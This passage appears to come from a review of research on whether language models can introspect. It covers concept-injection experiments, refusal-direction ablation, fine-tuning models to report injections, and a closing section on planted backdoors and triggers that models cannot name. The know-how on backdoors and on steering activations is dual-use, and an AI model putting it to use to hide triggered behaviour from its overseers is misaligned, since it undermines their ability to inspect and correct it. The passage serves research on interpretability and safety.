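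Opus 4.1 still failed on about 80% of the direct questions. Some injections may have been too weak to notice. But in one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had affected its wording even though it answered no. Lindsey suggests that a habit of refusing could be masking detection in such cases. Some older Claude models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, but other versions trained this way often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

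### A signal behind the denial

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for a hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. Their version of the test uses the intermediate results that a transformer stores for each position in the text, which later positions can read through attention. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while Qwen processed a fixed opening exchange they had written. They then removed the vector and asked Qwen whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message.

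The text was identical with and without an injection, and the vector was no longer acting on the model when it answered, so any difference in the answer had to come from the stored results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured this difference by reading the probability of "yes" from the output scores, which reveals changes too small to notice in a few dozen sampled replies.

With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone reading Qwen's replies would have concluded that it couldn't detect injections. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that described how information from earlier positions remains available to a transformer, rejected the idea that language models can't introspect, and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

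The logit lens gave further evidence. A difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48. It was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The difference fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

A signal can fade in the last layers without being a suppressed report. In one of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 was told to think about an unrelated word while copying a sentence. The word's representation had faded to its normal level by the final layer, as the task required. The fading in Qwen is harder to explain this way, because "yes" was a possible answer to the question and the intermediate layers favoured it. Still, the lens shows what Qwen would have answered if it had stopped at layer 60, and the remaining layers might incorporate other evidence as well as block the report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues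 did not disable anything in those layers to test this.

### Testing for a general disturbance

An injection might make a model less sure of all its answers, which would raise the probability of "yes" on any question where it is normally almost certain of "no". To test this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the same concepts and asked 34 control questions. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the Earth is a planet, and by up to 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

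Injecting concepts changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this was a larger change than on the question about injected thoughts. With the document about introspection, however, the change was larger on the question about injected thoughts, at 39.1 points. So uncertainty may explain some of the weaker effects, but it doesn't easily explain the largest one. Over 16 combinations of prompts, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for real concepts.

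Another test asked which concept the researchers had injected. Qwen saw a numbered list of nine concepts, in shuffled order, along with the option of no injection, and had to answer with a number. Simple accuracy would be misleading here. Qwen picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the right answer, but it also picked it for many of the other concepts, and its average rate across all nine was 43%. The researchers therefore calculated the mutual information between the injected concept $i$ and the chosen concept $j$:

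$$\text{MI} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} q(j \mid i)\,\log_2 \frac{q(j \mid i)}{q(j)}$$

Here $q(j \mid i)$ is the probability of choosing concept $j$ after injecting $i$, and $q(j)$ is the average of $q(j \mid i)$ over all nine injected concepts.

The mutual information would be 0 if Qwen always answered "programming" regardless of the injected concept, and $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, if it always named the right concept. The measured value was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with the document. 1.05 bits is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely options down to four or five.

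These figures come from layer 62, after the researchers removed the "no injection" option, so they measure what the network contained, not what Qwen would have answered. They show that information about the particular concept survived, which a general disturbance could not produce, but they don't show that Qwen represented the concept as injected. A stored trace of "love" could make Qwen favor that word on a list even if Qwen had no representation of where the trace came from. The highest value, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt under which Qwen was no better than chance at saying whether there had been an injection. Some researchers argue that yes-or-no detection doesn't depend on which concept is injected.

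### Why vague and false descriptions also helped

It would be natural to conclude that Qwen needed accurate information about itself. The rest of the experiment makes this doubtful. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with five documents or none, and scored each combination by balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{injection}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{no injection})\big]$$

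Guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the researchers correctly told Qwen that they had changed its activations, its accuracy was 50.1% with no document and about 70% with the document on introspection. When they falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights, its accuracy with the same document was 84%. When they said vaguely that a concept had been made "more salient", its accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text in mock Latin.

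Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that talk of altering a model's internals triggers a trained habit of denying that it has inner states. A convincing document might overcome this habit, and a vague question might never trigger it. Learned denial would explain why the document on introspection helped so much with the explicit descriptions, but not why filler, which can't teach a model about its own architecture, helped with the vague description.

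They also suggest that the vague question is easier, since it is only about whether some concept seems particularly salient. If an injection has left a strong trace of "death" in the network, "yes" is a true answer, and the model needs no representation of the injection to give it. The question with the correct description is about something done to the model, which is closer to a question about a second-order representation. Part of the improvement may therefore come from asking about the concept instead of the injection. Asking the vague question when the text itself had made a concept prominent would help to separate these explanations. If Qwen answered yes just as often, its success with injections would be little evidence that it can detect them.

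Other models responded differently to the same prompts. Qwen2.5-72B improved with almost any document, including the one about gardening. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.2% with the correct description and no document, but only 37.9% with the document on introspection, because it then claimed to detect a thought on 97% of trials where none had been injected. The document made Llama say yes more often without making its answers more informative. More reports of detection are evidence of a hidden ability only if false alarms stay low.

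### Removing the refusal direction

If a habit of refusal causes the denials, weakening it should produce more accurate reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, with 500 concepts. They found a refusal direction $r$ at each layer by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then removed some or all of the activation's component along that direction, with a weight $w$ for each group of layers:

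$$h' = h - w\,\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

Removing refusal directions raised the share of injections that Gemma reported from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma also named the right concept in 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%. Removing a random direction of matched size produced no such gain at most settings. Removing refusal directions also helped four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

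The 10.8% figure comes from an injection strength of 2. At a strength of 4, the unmodified Gemma reported about 38% of injections with no false alarms, so it behaved more like a detector with a high threshold than a model that denies every injection by rote. Removing the refusal direction seems to have lowered that threshold, which fits the increase in false alarms. A lower threshold helps only if there is a signal to detect, and there seems to have been one, because reports rose by 53 points while false alarms rose by about 7. If the model had only become more likely to answer yes, both would have risen by similar amounts.

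Macar and colleagues also found part of the mechanism that produces the "no". Certain features in the later layers, which they call gates, are most active when there is no injection, and they promote a negative answer. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset 200 gates to their values without an injection, reports of real injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their post-injection values on trials with no injection, Gemma claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

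With the gates reset, Gemma could still name many of the injected concepts. When the researchers began its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, it completed the sentence with the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% without the reset. A "no" from Gemma therefore doesn't mean the concept has disappeared from its activations. But naming the concept is weak evidence that Gemma detected the injection, since adding a vector for "bread" itself makes the word "bread" more likely.

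The gates still worked after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so they aren't simply the model's tendency to refuse. Gemma's denials seem to depend both on a default "no" that an injection has to overcome and on the tendency to refuse, which makes the default harder to overcome.

Macar and colleagues raised the detection rate further with a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the output of one layer on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, with no false alarms. Because the vector was the same whether or not there was an injection, the rest of the network, which the training left unchanged, had to distinguish the two cases. The vector contained a component that promotes "yes", which may have offset the gates.

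The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. With the vector in place, Gemma recognised 16.1% of replies that someone else had written for it, down from 36.3%. It also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer to an exam question. Its replies were shorter and more assertive. This helped with injections but seems to have harmed its reports about everything else the researchers tested except factual errors in text, where little changed.

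### Training a model to report injections

Lindsey had suggested that a little training might bring out abilities that a model's earlier training obscured. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report when a concept had been injected and to name it. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others, injecting each vector only at the last token of the prompt. The table gives their results for five of the models.

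| Model | Injections reported before training | After training | Right concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when the researchers had made none. The test concepts were new, so the models had not memorised a list of vectors. Even a 7-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, can therefore learn to report injections that it always denied before.

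But the trained Gemma had learned to recognise a particular family of directions, and it missed most other changes to its activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made new vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and gave them all the same average length. Gemma detected most of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors. The vectors made by principal component analysis (a standard way to find the main direction of variation in data) had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the training vectors, and Gemma detected only 1% of them.

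Training also taught the models to deny some real changes to their activations. Some training examples contained random noise of the same length as a concept vector, and the correct answer for these was that there had been no injection. Gemma gave this answer for 94% of the noise injections, which the researchers counted as a success. The answer is correct if the question is whether someone injected a meaningful concept, but false if the question is whether anyone altered the activations.

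The training also lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, though slightly weakening the trained adjustment recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. Learning to detect injections didn't help the models resist them. When the researchers used injections to push five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often after the training than before.

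### Learned denial or a new ability

When a model starts reporting injections after training, it may have stopped denying something it could already detect, or it may have learned to detect it. Comparing the rates before and after training can't distinguish these explanations, but considering how much the intervention could have added to the model can help. A document in the prompt changes no weights, removing a direction mainly takes something away, and a fixed bias vector contains nothing about the current trial. If accurate reports appear after changes like these, the network must already have been able to tell trials with an injection from trials without one. Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples, however, can build a new detector. Learned denial is therefore a good explanation for much of Gemma 3's failure to report injections. It is a plausible explanation for Qwen 32B, where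 the researchers changed only the prompt, but the effect of different prompts is hard to explain.

If a base model reported injections accurately and its chat version denied them, the case for learned denial would be strong. But Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on about 40% of trials with one. The base model didn't consistently deny injections, but its answers didn't indicate whether one had occurred.

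They found a similar pattern when they compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from different stages of training. Its answers became informative only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. When they repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they trained on the better responses alone, false alarms outnumbered detections. Randomly swapping the better and worse responses removed nearly all of the benefit, so the benefit depended on the contrast between them. Leaving out the safety examples made little difference.

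The training that turns a base model into an assistant may therefore both make accurate reports possible and suppress many of them. In these models, learned denial means that the finished model can distinguish more injections than it reports. It doesn't imply that the model answered correctly before this training.

Training seems more likely to have given Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models a new ability, or at least a new connection, than to have removed a general habit of denial. In Gemma 2, one simple formula for all concepts predicted fairly well how an injected vector would change the final layer. The formula worked almost as well before training as after it, so the injection already left an orderly trace in the untrained model. But that trace did not trigger a report when the researchers inserted it into the trained model. Training apparently converted information that was already present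 into a form that could produce the answer. The failure on vectors from other methods also suggests that the models learned to detect the kind of vectors they were trained on, since removing a general habit of denial should have helped with the other vectors too.

Testing models on questions absent from their training would make such results easier to interpret. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes this kind of test for small models, including billion-parameter ones that fail at introspection by default. A model learns to say which of ten sentences contains an injection, and is also tested on comparing the strengths of injections, which it wasn't trained to do. Success at the comparison would suggest that the model has something more general than a link between one signal and one answer, but wouldn't show whether it learned this in training or already had it. To find out, researchers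 could give the same training to a base model with no habit of denial and to its chat version. If both needed the same number of examples, the habit probably wasn't what had kept the chat version from reporting injections.

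## Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

In a concept-injection experiment, a model can correctly say that it detects an injected thought but then name the wrong concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* counted such replies as failures. But the model may still have some information to report about the injection, even if it is much less than a full answer requires.

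Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied these replies in two large open-weight models. They asked both models Lindsey's question and injected his 50 concepts and 771 others at many layers and strengths, in more than 61,000 injection trials for Qwen and 26,000 for Llama. The table leaves out incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
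|---|---|---|
| Injections reported, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Right concept named, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Neither model claimed to detect a thought when none was injected. However, Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

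"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models. It seems to be a default word for Qwen, which, with no injection, gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word" but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Llama is more likely to answer "Cloud" and gives "apple" only 0.01%, so a default word doesn't explain why it guesses "apple". In both models, the wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour by guessing at plausible causes.

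They also argue that a model with some access to the content should produce near misses, and that the wrong guesses were instead unrelated to the injected concepts. Their grading weakens this argument. The grading model was told to accept anything from the same area of meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning", so near misses counted as correct and only unrelated guesses could count as wrong. The better evidence is that the models named so few concepts correctly even under this generous standard.

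### When an injection makes "yes" more likely

A "yes" is evidence of detection only if the injection doesn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to everything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B it does. They measured the difference $d$ between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If those are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is

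$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Without an injection, the score $d$ was −3.96, a strong preference for "no". The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. Hahami and colleagues counted any rise above the normal level as a detection, which gave an accuracy of 97.3%, although the average score still favoured "no". They then made the same injections while asking unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the score rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The yes-or-no test therefore gave no evidence that this model detects injections.

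*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on 14 open-weight models, suggests a reason. Injections tended to move $d$ towards zero from either side. They made "yes" more likely for "Is the Earth flat?" and often less likely for "Is the Earth round?", as if the models had become less sure of everything. On average, injections shifted $d$ no more for the question about injected thoughts than for the factual questions. But the shift for the question about injected thoughts was much larger in some models and much smaller in others, and this explanation doesn't account for all of them.

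Counting "yes" answers can hide such a shift. If $d$ rises from −8 to −5, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.03% to 0.7%, and the model appears unaffected. The same rise from −2 to 1 takes the probability from 12% to 73%. A control question with an obvious answer can therefore seem to rule out a bias large enough to change the answer to a less obvious question.

Lederman and Mahowald found that injection changed Qwen's answers little on most of their 20 plain control questions. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered yes in 22.7% of injection trials. They then wrote decoys in the format of the real experiment, including one that told Qwen it would be given the sensation of having hands on half the trials. At one combination of layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. It also affirmed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump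 was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question at the same layer, but they suggest that an injection makes Qwen more likely to affirm strange claims in this format.

The two models' scores in the middle layers are harder to explain by a general bias towards "yes". In trials where the models answered that they had not detected a thought, the logit lens showed the ratio of "yes" to "no" rising far above normal and then falling in the late layers, much as in the smaller Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied. On the plain control questions, injections mostly lowered the ratio, whereas a general bias would have raised it.

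Another control tested whether the models' reports were about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen while it read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether someone had injected a thought into the model in the transcript. For injections at many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. For injections at some early layers, it said yes less often about the other model, and an earlier version of the paper cited this gap as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own state.

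Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The transcript had made the prompt much longer, so to check whether length mattered, they presented a similar transcript as a conversation with Qwen itself. Qwen's rate of reports fell about as low as it had for the other model, which suggests that prompt length had caused the gap. When asked about another model in a short prompt, Qwen said yes much more often, though often still less than when asked about itself.

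### Separating detection from naming

If one process both detects an injected concept and names it, anything that improves one ability should improve the other. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by priming. In the normal experiment, the model's first reply is a fixed "Ok." They replaced it with the name of the concept, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread." for no reason. The odd word alone never led Qwen or Llama to claim an injected thought. When the researchers also injected the concept, naming improved more than detection at every layer. The largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection in Qwen, and 9.3 and 7.8 in Llama.

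The difference in Llama is small, and almost any theory would predict that a visible clue helps with naming. For example, a model with a faint representation of bread might recognise it more easily after seeing the word. Priming therefore shows that naming can improve more than detection, but it doesn't show that detection doesn't use the content.

Stopping the injection early is a more direct test. Lederman and Mahowald normally kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reply, which made the concept's name more likely whether or not the model had identified anything. When they stopped adding it at the end of the question, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but with injections at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of its apparent success at naming there came from the vector acting on the words as Qwen wrote them. At layers 20 to 40, where Qwen detected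 the most injections, stopping early made no clear difference to naming, so something else must explain the correct answers at those layers.

Timing also suggests two processes. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while its correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen may start with a default guess such as "apple" and name the right concept only when the vector is strong enough to displace it.

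A scoring rule that requires both detection and naming can miss a model that detects a disturbance but can't name it. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another forum post, reports a null result under such a rule on one of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald tested. Lederman and Mahowald graded names leniently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### What a signal of abnormality can support

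A very simple signal could produce this pattern. Suppose part of a network computes only how far an activation $h$ lies from the average activation $\mu$ for ordinary text:

$$a = \lVert h - \mu \rVert$$

If an experimenter adds a concept vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to a typical activation, the activation moves a distance $a = \alpha\lVert v\rVert$. Vectors for "bread" and "oceans" that have the same length and are added with the same strength give the same value of $a$. If a later layer receives only this number, it can support the answer "something is odd", but it can't be used to tell which concept was added.

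In the smaller Qwen model, random vectors of the same length barely raised the probability of "yes", so detection there depends on direction as well as length. The gates in Gemma 3 27B may explain how a model can detect a disturbance without identifying its content, because many different features can suppress a gate, and the gate's low activation needn't indicate which one did.

One test in *Introspection or entropy?* checks whether a model can recognise the content of an injected concept without having to name it. The test injects either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades", then asks the model whether it detects a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models favoured "yes" significantly more when the injected concept matched the question. This would happen if the models detected only that something was abnormal, but general uncertainty would also produce this result.

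A signal of this kind can still be useful if it varies in strength and is tied to a position in the text. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence had the stronger injection. They repeated each comparison with the strengths swapped, so a preference for one position could not help. After they corrected for the model's usual preference, its accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. When only one of ten sentences contained an injection, the model identified it up to 88% of the time. A general shift towards "yes" can't explain either result, because the model had to choose between sentences.

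Both abilities depended on injecting in the early layers and fell to chance when the injection came much later. Hahami and colleagues found that attention heads respond to injections at every layer, and suggest that a late injection leaves too few layers for the model to combine these responses into an answer. So the model had usable information about the disturbance's location and strength, even though it gave no evidence of detection in the yes-or-no test. But it might have been picking the sentence whose activations stood out most, which requires no representation of its own processing.

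A model that has only a signal like this isn't concealing the concept when it fails to name it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that traces of the concept can remain in the network, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that these may not be available to the process that detects the injection. In that case, a truthful model would say that it notices something but can't tell what. Answering "apple" is confabulation, although asking what the thought is about encourages a guess.

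### Labels that come from activations

Singh and colleagues question whether even successful detection shows introspection. They require that the task depend on privileged access, so that the answer can't be inferred from the input alone, and that the model use second-order representations.

One illustration of the second condition is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be accurate and caused by the right internal state without the program representing that state as its own. A model also relies on its activations to classify the sentiment of a sentence, but that isn't generally considered introspection.

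One task that they re-examine borrows from neurofeedback. In human neurofeedback, a person might watch a circle whose size depends on a pattern of brain activity and try to make it larger. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted this for language models. They recorded a model's activation $h$ for each of many sentences about everyday conduct, chose a direction $w$, and labelled each sentence by its position along that direction:

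$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the boundary between the two groups. The model then saw some labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. In some versions, $w$ came from a probe for moral violations, and in others it was a principal component of the activations.

The models could predict the labels for some directions, and did better when a direction was easy to interpret and accounted for more of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a limited part of their own activity, which they called a "metacognitive space". If they are right, a state could affect a model's behaviour without the model being able to report it, because the state lies along a direction the model can't monitor.

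But a model can also predict such a label by reading the sentence. If the direction separates kind acts from cruel ones, the model can give kind sentences one label and cruel sentences the other. Singh and colleagues tested this on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When they trained the moral probe on randomly shuffled labels, the resulting direction had no clear meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, they trained classifiers on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. These classifiers did at least as well as the models when given the same number of examples.

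A reanalysis found a similar problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for instance by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Gemma 3 27B originally predicted one set of labels with 48% accuracy. In the reanalysis, a classifier reached 57% using only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". This shows that the labels are partly predictable without access to Gemma's beliefs. It doesn't show that Gemma used the names in the same way, because the classifier had many more examples to learn from than the 30 in Gemma's prompt.

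The result with shuffled labels has two possible explanations. The models may never have monitored their activations, or the shuffled direction may lie outside the limited set of directions they can monitor. Directions that are easy to interpret are also likely to be the easiest to infer from text, so both explanations predict the pattern Ji-An and colleagues found. Telling them apart requires a state that varies while the text stays the same.

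Aoki and colleagues created this situation to test a related claim, that models can control the activations they monitor. Ji-An and colleagues had asked models to write sentences matching a label, which a model could do just by writing about something kind. Aoki and colleagues instead told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe for a property such as positive sentiment scored the model's activations from 0 to 100. The model saw the score and had to raise it without being told what it measured.

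In a main test with neutral sentences, the probe's output became more positive over the session whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. Without the negative and random conditions, the rise could have looked like successful control. Across all models, datasets and layers, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

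These results don't settle whether models can monitor their activations. A person can feel their heart beating without being able to slow it down, and a model might register a state it can't change. The fixed sentence also limits how much the activations can vary. But the experiment removes much of the support for the earlier claim about control, since the models showed no reliable control once they couldn't achieve it by choosing their words.

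### Telling an injection from a prompt

Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition. But Singh and colleagues object that in the usual design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so we can't tell from a correct "yes" which of the two the model detected.

One experiment tested whether models were detecting injected thoughts specifically or reacting to anything unusual, by adding a condition in which only the prompt was unusual. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the models could say only whether there was an injected thought, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected many real injections with very few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also frequently classified the unusual prompts as injections.

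On its own, this mistake is fairly excusable, because a prompt that tells a model it is obsessed with sushi does put a thought about sushi into it, in the everyday sense, and the models had no better answer to choose. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with a separate option for a manipulated prompt. Llama performed close to chance and chose the injection option too often. Qwen mostly chose the option for no intervention. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, failed this version as well.

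A lack of introspection alone wouldn't explain this failure, because the manipulation was written in the prompt, and anyone who read it could have identified those trials without access to the model's activations. The models may have misunderstood the options or ignored an obvious clue, so their mistakes aren't a pure measure of what they can detect inside themselves.

Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that these models can introspect. They accept that a model could monitor its states without knowing where those states came from, and that training could probably teach a model to tell injections from prompts without giving it any self-monitoring. They suggest looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. Experimenters could also check whether the signal responds to an intervention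 itself or only to something that usually accompanies one, such as a long activation vector.

### Null results and models that outsiders cannot test

Ferrara used stricter controls in testing eight smaller open-weight models, which did no better than chance. Comparing altered runs with unaltered ones prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "yes". But the alteration itself could still push the model towards "yes", so Ferrara also tested random changes meant to disrupt the output by the same amount. The disruption fully matched in only one model. Ferrara also gave another copy of the model only the visible text, to estimate how much an outsider could infer.

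Ferrara measured detection by the chance that an altered run gets a higher detection score $g$ than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{unaltered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{unaltered}})$$

The result was 0.5007, where 0.5 means guessing. With 11,216 pairs of runs, Ferrara could rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points, which is a much stronger result than failing to find an effect. The models' reports contained essentially no information about these changes.

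Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lederman and Mahowald's, because their models were far larger and they searched for the layers and strengths that worked best. It is harder to reconcile with Hahami and colleagues' finding that a small Llama model could locate an altered sentence. The choice of layers may explain part of the difference. One large part of Ferrara's study made changes at layers 8 to 31, while Hahami and colleagues' model succeeded mainly with changes at layers 0 to 5. The tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

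In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of research on concept injection and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined how models' denials relate to what they have learned to say about being an AI, and tested how much of the evidence other factors could explain. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, but that nobody can give a definitive answer yet.

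Shiller adds that the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only the leading companies can test directly. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model but can't inject a vector into it. The review argues that researchers with access now have to show that these models differ from open-weight ones, which can produce similar results for reasons other than introspection.

Some evidence suggests that they do differ. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's study, generally did best, although the trend across models was uneven. When Lindsey replaced Opus 4.1's answer with "bread", adding the "bread" vector beforehand made the model more likely to accept the word as its own. A bare signal of abnormality wouldn't explain why it accepted that particular word. But the model might only have been checking whether "bread" fitted its earlier activations, which doesn't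 require it to represent those activations as its own. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their three-option test on Lindsey's models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

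## Backdoors and trained habits that models cannot describe

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a habit learned this way can affect every later conversation, whereas concept injection changes the model's activations for a single conversation. Because researchers choose the training examples, they know what habit they trained and can check whether the model describes it correctly.

In one experiment in *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. The examples didn't call these choices risky, but the models later described themselves as inclined to take risks. Models do much worse at predicting their behaviour across ordinary evaluations, perhaps because no single habit stands out as strongly there.

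Betley and colleagues also planted backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a rare trigger, such as a particular word in the prompt. Some models could report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent. By default, though, they could not state the trigger.

### Why a constant habit is easier to report

Researchers often fine-tune a model by adding a small adapter and leaving the original weights alone. In the most common design, called LoRA, a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$ computes

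$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

Training changes only the small matrices $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, so the adapter adds $\alpha(a \cdot x)\,b$. This addition always lies along the direction $b$, and the input changes only its size and sign.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 2 9B with a rank-1 adapter in one layer. Every reply to their test questions correctly described the habit. Replacing the adapter with one fixed vector added to the activations worked just as well. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write insecure code, it described the habit in 85% of its replies with the adapter and 87% with a fixed vector.

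If training pushes a model towards risk on every prompt, it also does so when the prompt is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model can pick the riskier option, as it does in questions about lotteries. The habit then produces a correct report without the model having to represent itself as having the habit. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, so the reports don't seem to come from a general ability to describe oneself.

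A backdoored behaviour stays off until its trigger appears, so if a question about the model's habits doesn't include the trigger, the behaviour may not be active for the model to report. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes using adapters and fixed vectors to train models to take risks only when a trigger was present. The models learned the conditional behaviour but did worse on questions about it than Betley and colleagues' models.

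### The reversal curse

Even a model that can tell it has a backdoor faces a further obstacle in naming the trigger. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained to produce B from A often cannot produce A from B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but 0.1% of the time when a question gave the name and asked for the description. Models had no such trouble when the fact was in the prompt, so they could follow the logic but lacked a way to retrieve the fact from their weights in the other direction.

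Training for a backdoor has a fixed direction too. If $c$ is a prompt that contains the trigger and $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the planted reply, fine-tuning typically minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

This rewards the model for producing the behaviour when the input contains the trigger. To name the trigger, the model would have to go from a description of the behaviour to the word that sets it off. No term in the sum rewards that, because the trigger appears only as an input and the model never has to predict it.

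Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested how much this matters. Models given ordinary training still scored close to 0% on reversed questions. Models trained to fill in hidden words scored between 16.7% and 100%, depending on the facts and the type of model. On the three sets of facts that allowed it, they repeated this training but never hid the item that the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three.

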